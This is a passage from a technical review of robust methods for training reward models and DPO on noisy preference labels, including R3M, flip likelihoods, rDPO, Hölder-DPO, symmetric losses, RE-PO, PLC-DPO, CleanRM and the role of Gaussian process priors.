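Bukharin and colleagues also offer a justification that needs no prior. Their Theorem 4.4 concerns a finite set of prompts and outputs with d scores to estimate in total. There are n labels, of which s have non-zero true corrections, and both the scores and the corrections are bounded. With a penalty of λ = 1/n, the theorem says that with high probability

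(1/n) Σ (m̂ᵢ − mᵢ)² + (1/n) Σ (δ̂ᵢ − δᵢ)² ≤ (4/κ²)(4s + C₀d)/n.

Hats mark estimates, C₀ is a constant, and κ, which depends on the bounds, is at most 1/4. If s is no larger than d, the bound shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. The paper concludes that R3M can learn the true reward and identify the outliers.

At this penalty, however, R3M makes no corrections. The objective in the theorem averages the log-likelihood over the labels but adds up the penalties:

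−(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ Σ |δᵢ|.

Multiplying the objective by n gives each label a penalty of nλ|δ|, which is |δ| when λ = 1/n. The slope of the logistic loss is always smaller than 1 in absolute value, so a nonzero correction δ lowers the loss by less than the penalty it adds, and the best value of every correction is zero. The method then reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model, with a bound on the scores.

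The theorem then shows that standard Bradley-Terry training tolerates a small number of corrupted labels. This is useful to know but gives no reason to prefer R3M. The theorem also doesn't establish that R3M finds outliers. Most of the true corrections are zero, so setting every correction to zero is enough to make the second term on the left small.

The training algorithm applies λ to each label without the factor of 1/n, so the same penalty has a very different effect there. With 10,000 labels, a penalty of 1/n would put the threshold at 9.2, and R3M would correct nearly every label. The robot experiments use penalties between 0.1 and 0.9 per label, which in the theorem's units is between 0.1/n and 0.9/n, below the value the theorem requires.

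Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, raise the separate objection that the error vanishes only if the share of corrupted labels shrinks to zero as the data grow, and they see no reason why it would. If the share stays at 10%, the right-hand side never falls below 25.6, which permits a typical error of about five points in every margin.

### Robot experiments

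The case for R3M therefore depends on its experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A program produced the preference labels from the true reward and added one of three kinds of noise, each at three levels. They report returns as a fraction of those achieved by training on the true reward, averaged over 10 random seeds. R3M beat the ordinary logistic loss in 26 of the 27 settings.

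In nine of these settings the program drew each label with probability σ(D/T), where D is the true difference in reward and T is a temperature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores, so the logistic loss is already the correct likelihood and no label is an outlier. R3M still did better, so its gains did not come from a better match to the noise. At T = 2, with a cap of 0.1, it scored 0.85 against 0.67 on Ant and 0.65 against 0.41 on Hopper.

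Tuning may account for part of R3M's gains over the baseline. R3M had nine possible penalties to try in addition to the settings it shared with the baseline, and the experimenters chose among them all by the performance of the resulting policy. A method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky run. The best penalty also varied without an obvious pattern. With the same noise at a temperature of 1, it was 0.7 for HalfCheetah, 0.5 for Ant and 0.8 for Hopper.

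Another kind of noise simulated a short-sighted judge who gives more weight to the most recent steps. These errors depend on the content of the pair rather than occurring at random. With the most short-sighted judge, R3M raised the HalfCheetah result from 0.69 to 0.79.

The last kind is closest to the outliers that R3M assumes. In each batch of 64 pairs, the program reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true differences in reward. The table gives the result for the logistic loss first, then for R3M.

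| Task | 6.25% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R3M did worse than the other method only on HalfCheetah with the fewest reversed labels. With a quarter of the labels reversed, both methods largely failed. A cap limits the influence of each bad label, but the combined influence of many bad labels can still outweigh that of the rest. The differences in the table are mostly small compared with the variation between seeds, which for R3M on Hopper reached a standard deviation of 0.43. That nearly all the results favor R3M is therefore better evidence than any single cell.

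### Dialogue and summaries

Bukharin and colleagues also added corrections to DPO and used it to train Llama-2 7B, a language model from 2023, on two existing sets of human preference labels. On 800 prompts for each task, Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained model's answers against those the model gave before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
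| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| DPO after filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering means training once, dropping the pairs whose learned margin falls below a threshold, and training again, which doubles the compute. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue. Dropout, a general method for reducing overfitting that makes no assumptions about label errors, achieved almost half of R3M's gain on dialogue but lowered performance on summaries.

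Win rates do not distinguish ties from losses, but the paper also reports a score based on wins minus losses, from which one can calculate the loss rates. R3M lost 11.5% of its comparisons on dialogue and 11.1% on summaries, against 11.2% and 9.0% for DPO. Compared with DPO, R3M mainly turned ties into wins. Its wins exceeded its losses by 52.6 percentage points on dialogue and 51.0 on summaries, against 48.7 for DPO on both. With 800 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the methods on this measure is about 3.5 points if their results are independent, so neither gain is much larger than one standard error. Both methods were tested on the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

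R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both data sets contain noisy preferences, with more of them in the summary data. But R3M can also correct labels when nobody has made an error. Suppose the two outputs in every pair differ by 1.5 points and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Then 18% of labels have a margin of −1.5, and R3M with a penalty of 0.75 corrects all of them. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that corrections may absorb regions where the reward is not smooth.

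The experimenters also asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with a sample of the labels, and it agreed less often with the corrected ones. This is some evidence that those labels are unusual, although an AI judge and a trained model may share preferences and so disagree with the same people.

The corrections on summaries were also mild. The available penalties were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, so a corrected label kept at least 65% of the weight that the logistic loss would have given it. If the improvement is real, it came from reducing the weight of about a tenth of the labels by at most 35%.

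### Later methods

Luo and colleagues simulated preference data with known errors. One of their fits put absolute-value penalties on the corrections, as R3M does. When labels were flipped at random, this fit had a relative error of 0.393, compared with 0.632 for the ordinary logistic fit and 0.162 for a fit to the correct labels. Most of the gain was in the scale of the scores. The angle between the estimated and true directions, which determines how the model ranks outputs, fell only from 0.383 to 0.377.

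Corrections improved the direction more when only clear-cut labels were flipped, the case they are designed for, reducing the angle from 0.150 to 0.121. The fit flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones. Only about one flag in five was right, so the corrections would be of little use as a list of suspected errors.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because a single choice carries too little information for anyone to reliably identify it as an error. Luo and colleagues prove that if half the labels were reversed, even someone who knew the true scores would misjudge whether a label was reversed 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 4.7% of the time when they differ by 3.

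Their own method assigns each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the label's probability as wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m). A label with w = 1 counts as usual, one with w = ½ has no influence, and one with w = 0 counts as its opposite. The penalty levels off for very unreliable labels, so the method can reverse a label for a finite penalty, whereas R3M can only limit the label's influence. In the simulation with clear-cut flips, 91% of the method's flags were correct.

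The flags were less precise with a language model. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons and flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random. At most half of the labels they flagged had actually been flipped. Their model still won 53% to 55% of comparisons against one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, while the win rate of DPO trained on the flipped labels fell from 46% to 35% as more labels were flipped. The test did not include R3M.

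A rival method, PLC-DPO, blends each label with its reverse according to a fixed formula. It did about as well, with an average win rate of 54.0% against 54.1%, even though it spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. The improvement therefore can't come mainly from picking out the wrong labels, at least for PLC-DPO.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Winsorized DPO as a way to limit the influence of outlying pairs by reweighting them. Winsorizing is an old statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. The paper's revised version, *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the margin to steer training and argues that earlier robust methods overlook how unreliable comparisons distort whole batches.

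Zhu and colleagues assign weights to individual words and word fragments within an answer. They analyze when reweighting brings the training gradient closer to the one that clean labels would give. They find no benefit if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model at the scale that the model assumes. If a fixed share of labels is flipped, they find that reweighting helps when this share exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. That probability is one half at the start of training, and reducing a pair's weight then removes more good information than bad.

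## Reward models that assume some labels are flipped

R3M limits the influence of a contradicting label but never eliminates it. Reducing that influence to nearly zero requires a redescending loss. The simplest noise model that produces one is the flip model, which assumes that some recorded labels are the reverse of the intended ones.

### The flip likelihood

Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and a random share ε of the labels then come out reversed. A label with margin m has probability

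P(m) = (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m).

*Boosting in the presence of label noise* (Bootkrajang and Kabán, 2013) uses this likelihood for logistic regression. It gives each class a separate flip rate and estimates the rates together with the classifier.

The same formula describes annotators who toss a coin with probability 2ε and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry, because half of the coin tosses land on each output. Call a label genuine if it did not come from a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a label is genuine is

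g(m) = (1 − 2ε)σ(m) / P(m).

Differentiating −log P(m) gives the label weight:

w(m) = (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / P(m) = σ(−m) · g(m).

The weight is therefore the logistic weight times the probability that the label is genuine. This explains why the earlier weights were low when we assumed that 5% of labels are flipped. Under that assumption, the label in the rental example has a 46% chance of being genuine, and a label with a margin of −6 has a 4% chance.

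A label's gradient is largest when the margin m equals −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. This margin is −1.47 for a 5% flip rate and −0.69 for 20%. As the margin falls further, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at −log ε.

This loss, unlike R3M's capped loss, comes from a proper noise model, so the earlier proof for choices applies to it directly. Believing the flip model gives someone a Bayesian reason to ignore extreme outliers, and the model determines how much to discount them.

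Allowing for flipped labels makes the loss non-convex. Suppose earlier comparisons put a margin at −6 with a variance of 2, and four annotators then all choose the lower-scoring output. With the logistic loss, the estimate moves to −0.68. With a 5% flip rate, the loss has two local minima, one at −5.4, which amounts to treating all four labels as flips, and one at −1.1, which amounts to mostly accepting them. The minimum at −1.1 has a slightly lower loss, but training could stop at either. Bassett and Deride's defence of the mode also no longer applies, because it relied on a concave log posterior.

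Convex alternatives have limits of their own. Bootkrajang and Kabán cite a 2010 result by Long and Servedio that random label flips defeat every boosting method with a convex objective. (Boosting combines many simple classifiers into one.)

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two variants of DPO also start from an assumed flip rate c but do not redescend. In DPO, the margin measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The variant called cDPO smooths the labels, so that each one counts partly as a vote for the other output:

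loss(m) = −(1 − c) log σ(m) − c log σ(−m).

cDPO gives each label a weight of σ(−m) − c. Smoothing lowers every weight by c, so it hardly discounts outliers and mainly affects labels that fit well. With c = 0.05, a label raises its margin only up to 2.94 and lowers it beyond that. Fujisawa and colleagues' list of objectives has a minus sign before the term for the other output, which would turn cDPO into a rescaled version of the next method.

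Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the vote for the other output and rescales:

loss(m) = [−(1 − c) log σ(m) + c log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2c).

If c is the true flip rate, this loss averaged over flipped and unflipped labels equals the logistic loss on the intended label, so the errors from flipped labels cancel, but only on average. Statisticians call this an unbiased correction of the risk, or expected loss. The weight is σ(−m) + c/(1 − 2c), so rDPO gives every label, including outliers, more weight than Bradley-Terry does.

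The table gives label weights for an assumed flip rate of 5%.

| Method | Margin 3 | Margin 0 | Margin −3 | Margin −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| rDPO | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The rDPO loss corrects for flipped labels on average, but it does not estimate how likely a particular label is to be wrong. It is not the negative logarithm of any probability, because at a margin of 10 the recorded choice would have a probability of 1.74.

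The correction also becomes erratic when flips are common. At a 40% flip rate, rDPO adds 2 to every label weight. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the labels in a sample of the UltraFeedback preference data set and gave rDPO the true rate. The rDPO model's answers beat reference answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for DPO and 54.4% for cDPO.

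### The influence of a flipped label

Fujisawa and colleagues compare such methods by their influence functions, which measure how fast the fitted parameters change as a small share of flipped labels enters the data. For DPO, the influence function is proportional to the average training gradient on the flipped labels. They test whether each method is redescending, meaning that the influence vanishes as the flipped labels become ever more extreme. They classify cDPO, rDPO and a further variant, Dr. DPO, as bounded but not redescending, like DPO itself.

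The classification of Dr. DPO is doubtful. The loss they give for it is

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a tuning constant. Differentiating this gives each label a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m), which does fall to zero for extreme outliers.

Their own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the usual measure of distance between the model and the data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with one that is less sensitive to contamination. The influence of a flipped label then has an additional factor σ(m)^γ, which shrinks to zero as the label becomes more extreme. (Here γ is a tuning constant, not the penalty on roughness.) The version that they train minimises the average of

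−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ).

At the default γ = 2, the weight is 6σ(m)²σ(−m)², which is 0.375 at a margin of 0 and 0.012 at margins of −3 and 3. At −3, this is a much harsher discount than the flip likelihood applies.

Fujisawa and colleagues assume tail contamination in order to estimate the share of flipped labels and identify them. They suppose that some setting of the model reproduces the clean data exactly, and that σ(m)^γ averages close to zero over the flipped labels at that setting. This means the correct model would assign nearly every flipped label a very low probability. At γ = 2, σ(m)^γ for a flipped label is 0.002 if the true scores differ by 3, 0.07 if they differ by 1, and 0.25 if they are equal. The assumption therefore suits data in which one output is usually far better than the other.

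Their controlled tests favour such data. In one, a language model wrote continuations of film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. The experimenters dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, leaving 10,000 for training, and flipped up to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods tested at every flip rate. The table shows how its detection of flips depended on γ when 40% of the labels were flipped.

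| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

At the default setting, nearly all the labels the method flagged had been flipped, but it missed about 45% of the flips. Detection was almost perfect on a set of dialogues in which GPT-4 had rewritten the preferred answers, which probably made them easy to tell from the rejected ones.

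With 40% of labels flipped in a multilingual dialogue set, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. It won 60.6% when trained with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. The four methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model.

The method estimated that about 25% of the original human labels in Anthropic's HH data set were wrong. This estimate is hard to interpret because it varies with γ and nobody knows whether tail contamination holds there. Many of the removed examples involved harmful requests to which both answers supplied information. The rankings of such pairs may be inconsistent even if nobody recorded the wrong choice. Fujisawa and colleagues say that they treat the majority's opinion as the target and deviations from it as noise.

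Even so, removing the flagged labels improved every method tested. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

### Losses that random flips cannot mislead

A loss is symmetric if loss(m) + loss(−m) equals a constant K at every margin. If a random share ε of labels are flips, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) loss(m) + ε loss(−m) = (1 − 2ε) loss(m) + εK.

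Flipped labels only rescale the clean loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimize the loss with or without them. This holds for any flip rate below one half, even if the rate is unknown.

The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric, and its weight, σ(m)σ(−m), redescends. The ramp loss is linear between margins of −1 and 1 and flat elsewhere, so its weight also redescends. A symmetric loss doesn't need a redescending weight, though. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is symmetric and gives every label the same weight.

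Some methods from the influence analysis also belong to this family. At γ = 2, the values of the practical Hölder-DPO loss at m and −m always sum to −1, so its resistance to random flips doesn't depend on tail contamination. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss.

With this protection, a developer can no longer rely on the size of the gaps between scores. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising any of the common symmetric losses ranks outputs correctly, but not that it recovers how far apart they are. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and nothing else constrains the scores, the sigmoid loss pushes A's lead to infinity, just as it would at 90%. The logistic loss gives a lead of 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%. They also show that a correct ranking is enough for reinforcement learning to improve on the starting model. However, the amount of improvement depends on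 the size of the gaps.

Symmetric losses aren't noise models either. For the sigmoid loss, the sum of exp(−loss(m)) and exp(−loss(−m)) is 1.21 at a margin of 0 and approaches 1.37 at large margins, whereas a negative log-likelihood would give a constant sum. Symmetric losses are justified by what minimises the expected loss, without a prior or posterior.

In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where larger digits had higher rewards, flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback, with a 3-billion-parameter language model and 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. It was already three points ahead with no added flips, so random flips explain only part of its advantage.

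Nishimori and colleagues also allow different flip rates depending on whether the first or second output is truly better. They argue that in preference data these rates reduce to a single average, because swapping the two outputs reverses the label. This works for an annotator who tends to pick whichever answer comes first, if the order is random. But it fails for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, because those flips depend on the outputs, whatever their order. They leave this kind of noise to future work.

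Random flips may do little harm even with ordinary losses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the model's representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, each with its own preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero for flip rates up to

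½ − O(((2 + κ)/κ) √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of labels and κ measures how tight the clusters are. With enough data, the tolerable rate thus approaches one half. When the clusters overlap or flips are very common, the model needs far more data.

### Learning how reliable each annotator is

The flip likelihood can also have a different flip rate for each annotator. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let η be the probability that a given annotator records the intended choice. After each label, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct:

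q = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

Training alternates between computing q for each label and updating the scores, weighting the recorded choice by q and its reverse by 1 − q. An annotator's new reliability is the average q of their labels. This method, called expectation-maximisation, has long been used for crowd work. In practice, RE-PO updates everything in small batches and blends each new reliability with the old one.

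For the label in the rental example, q is 0.49 if the annotator's reliability is 95% and 0.07 if it is 60%. The net pull on the margin is q − σ(m), which is 0.44 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. These are exactly the weights from the flip likelihood. Cao and colleagues write that a low q reverses the update, moving it towards the true preference. But their algorithm recomputes q before every step, so whenever the reliability η exceeds one half, q − σ(m) stays positive and the label's pull can shrink toward zero but never reverse.

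The calculation of q is Bayesian, but the scores and reliabilities are maximum-likelihood estimates without a prior. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's choice probabilities are perfectly calibrated. That is a strong assumption, because the model is trained on the same labels that may be wrong. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

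The main RE-PO experiments use data without annotator names, so they assign every label to one virtual annotator. With DPO as the base method, RE-PO is then a direct test of the plain flip likelihood. The win rates below are length-adjusted and come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
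|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also improved three other training objectives on both models, although label smoothing did better in two of those six cases. The gain on Mistral was 7 points with a starting reliability of 90%, but between 2 and 3 points at 55%, 75% or 99%.

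Cao and colleagues then used MultiPref, a data set with 227 identified annotators, and estimated a separate reliability for each one. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. They did not compare this with a single reliability shared by all annotators, so the results don't show whether the gain came from treating annotators separately.

### Clean, flipped and tied pairs

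Two outputs may be about equally good, in which case neither the recorded choice nor its reverse deserves much weight. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore sorts each pair softly into three states: clean, flipped and tied. It standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Standardised margins well above zero count as evidence for a clean label, those well below zero for a flipped one and those near zero for a tie.

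The three weights add up to 1, and each multiplies the loss for its state. The clean state uses the DPO loss, the flipped state uses the DPO loss for the reverse choice, and the tied state uses log(1 + exp(|m|)), which discourages a large margin in either direction. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually adds the correction, mostly for pairs with one dominant state.

The weights resemble posterior probabilities, but Cho and colleagues say they are not calibrated probabilities from a model of the data. This is because the margins are standardised, so a label can agree with the model and still count as evidence of a flip if its margin is below average. In a diagnostic test, the flipped state's share of the total weight rose with corruption but exceeded the actual rate. It was 26.5% when 5% of labels were corrupted and 47% when 30% were.

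Models trained with PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with models trained with DPO, across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark. rDPO came next with 55.5%. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, slightly worse than DPO, so its success in the tests by Cao and colleagues did not carry over here. A reward model judged most of these comparisons.

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels at random and compared the results with DPO trained on clean labels. They report win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the small Vicuna benchmark.

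| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |

Each cell has only about 80 prompts and one training run, so differences of a few points mean little, as PLC-DPO's rise at 20% suggests. The decline of rDPO is too large to dismiss as noise.

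Removing the flipped state reduced PLC-DPO's average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state reduced it only to 57.6%. The tied state mattered more when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal quality. PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of its comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6% of its own. On MultiPref, the average weight of the tied state barely differed between pairs on which annotators were unanimous (0.081) and pairs that divided them (0.090).

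### Flip rates that vary between examples

A single flip rate is a strong assumption, since people presumably make more mistakes on difficult pairs. But if the rate can vary freely from pair to pair, collecting more labels cannot separate mistakes from real disagreement. Suppose 70% of a very large group choose A over B. It could be that 70% prefer A and nobody made a mistake, that everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are flipped, or that 90% prefer A and 25% of the labels are flipped.

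If all pairs share one flip rate ε, we can estimate it from pairs with very unequal scores, because the share of labels choosing the better output never exceeds 1 − ε, however large the difference in scores. This doesn't work if each pair has its own rate. A Bayesian can still put a prior on the rates, but for a pair like the one above, the labels alone cannot correct a mistaken prior.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, face this problem with feedback on single responses, such as likes and dislikes. Let p be the true probability of a positive judgement, μ the chance that a positive judgement is recorded as negative, and ν the chance of the reverse. The probability of recorded positive feedback is

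(1 − μ − ν)p + ν,

which gives one equation for three unknowns at every response. They therefore add a small set of trusted labels, equal to 5% of the training data in their experiments.

CleanRM first trains a network to predict μ and ν for each response, and uses these rates to turn each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the network until the joint distribution of responses and estimated labels is close to that of the trusted set. Closeness is measured by optimal transport, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Even if p were known exactly from the trusted set, there would be only one equation for the two unknown rates, so the proof that CleanRM finds the right rates needs a further assumption about local identifiability.

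The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a positive label, it is

[(1 − ν) loss₁ − μ loss₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

where loss₁ and loss₀ are the ordinary losses for a positive and a negative label. If μ and ν both equal c, this is the rDPO correction. It is unbiased if the rates are right, and like rDPO it does the opposite of discounting. With the logistic loss, a positive label's pull grows by μ/(1 − μ − ν), so labels from the noisiest responses pull hardest.

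Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three data sets with simulated label flips, at rates that varied with the response. The table gives R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the scores explain. TrainRef is the strongest competitor and also uses the trusted labels. The last two rows show versions of CleanRM with one part replaced.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
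|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error, though several other methods had lower absolute errors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with CleanRM's scores as the reward had a safety score of 0.794 on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. The score was 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

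The row for forward correction is the most relevant to the Bayesian argument. Forward correction puts the estimated flip rates inside the likelihood, so it is the flip likelihood with a separate rate for each response, and it discounts improbable labels. It did better than no correction on all three data sets, but worse than the corrected risk, which amplifies improbable labels and lets the errors cancel.

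## Whether a Gaussian process prior describes reward functions

Every robust method discussed so far sets a label's weight from its margin, which is computed from the fitted scores. Under the Bayesian reading, those scores depend on the prior as well as the labels. The prior therefore helps determine which labels contradict the fit, and the noise model determines how heavily to discount them.

Putting a Gaussian process prior with mean zero on a reward function means assuming that scores average zero, that they have a fixed typical size, and that outputs with a high kernel value between them have similar scores.

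The typical size is the easiest of these to check. If the difference between two outputs' scores has a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators will disagree on about 41% of pairs. The annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* disagreed on 27.4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.35.

The assumption that similar answers have similar rewards is harder to defend for text. Adding "not" to a sentence or changing one digit in a calculation can ruin an answer while barely changing its wording. Suppose each score has a prior variance of 1 and the kernel value between a right answer and a nearly identical wrong one is 0.9. The right answer's lead, meaning its score minus the wrong answer's, has a prior variance of 0.2. About 316 annotators would all have to choose the right answer before the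 MAP estimate of its lead reached 3. With a kernel value of 0, about 32 would be enough.

### What comparisons leave to the prior

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so we can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any choice probability. DPO relies on this. Its implied reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in every comparison (*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, 2025).

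A preference label depends only on the difference between two scores, so under a Gaussian process prior, the prior mean determines their average. If two outputs have equal prior variance, their average score is independent of the difference, and a label on that pair leaves the average at the prior mean of zero. A single Bradley-Terry label that gives a difference of 0.67 therefore produces scores of 0.33 and −0.33, whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. This is harmless when a developer ranks answers to one prompt, but it makes scores for different prompts hard to compare.

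Developers often fix the constants by other means. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes normalising rewards to a mean of zero for each prompt as common practice. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for software tool use, adds a centring penalty. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a training library, defines such a penalty as the square of the sum of a pair's two scores and recommends a coefficient of 0.01. As a prior, this penalty is a Gaussian on the sum with a standard deviation of about 7, and it does not restrict the lead.

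The prior also determines the scores of outputs unlike any in the data. With a squared-exponential kernel, these scores approach zero, so a string of gibberish could outrank every answer that the model learned from the labels to score below zero.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, note that reward-model data typically contain a single comparison per prompt. Without a prior or any link between prompts, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the chosen output's reward advantage over the rejected one would be infinite. A prior with no correlation between prompts would make the estimate finite, but it would still favour the chosen output, so no label would contradict the fit. A lone label can be an outlier only because a kernel or a neural network ties its pair to other pairs.

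### One report in two contexts

Suppose an assistant can answer a medical question in plain or technical language. The person asking is a patient in context A and a doctor in context B. We know that the plain answer is one point better for patients, so its lead is +1 in context A. One doctor then reports a lead of −1 in context B. The report has Laplace noise of scale 0.5, and the lead in each context has a prior variance of 1.

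Let ρ be the prior correlation between the two leads. If the kernel is a similarity between contexts multiplied by a similarity between answers, ρ is the kernel value between the contexts. Given the patients' lead, the prior for the doctors' lead m is Gaussian with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The MAP estimate therefore minimises

(m − ρ)² / 2(1 − ρ²) + 2|m + 1|.

For m above −1, the slope is zero at m = ρ − 2(1 − ρ²). If this value is below −1, the minimum is at −1. The table also gives the estimate under Gaussian noise with the same variance. The last column is for Bradley-Terry labels instead of the numerical report. It gives the number of doctors who would have to choose the technical answer, with none choosing the plain one, to make the plain answer's estimated lead negative.

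| Correlation ρ | Estimate, Laplace noise | Estimate, Gaussian noise | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.40 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 | −0.16 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0, the Laplace estimate equals the doctor's report. With a correlation of 0.95, it is about 0.76, not far below the 0.95 that the prior predicted before the doctor answered. The data and the noise model are the same in both cases, so the report becomes an outlier only because of the kernel. The estimates under both noise models change sign at the same correlation, about 0.78. Using the posterior mean would not help much, since under Laplace noise it moves from −0.73 to 0.76.

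Small modelling choices can produce this difference. If the kernel between contexts is squared-exponential, reducing its bandwidth to 27% of the original lowers a correlation of 0.95 to 0.5, and the Laplace estimate then equals the report again.

Someone unsure about the kernel should treat the report as evidence about it. The report is about nine times as probable under a correlation of 0 as under 0.95, so a person who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give a correlation of 0 a probability of about 90%. A method with a fixed kernel cannot make this update, whatever noise model it uses.

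### Rewards that change abruptly

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their discussion of R3M. They note that developers often assume smooth rewards, although a real reward may change abruptly in some regions. Trying to fit those regions can distort the scores elsewhere. They say that R3M can reduce this distortion by modelling data from the non-smooth regions as outliers, but that this does not improve learning in those regions.

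If doctors and patients want different answers, robust regression may correct a doctor's label even when it accurately reports the doctor's preference. The model's scores then stay accurate for patients but remain wrong for doctors. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if doctors are rare and the model has too little capacity to serve both groups, but it doesn't show that the doctor made an error.

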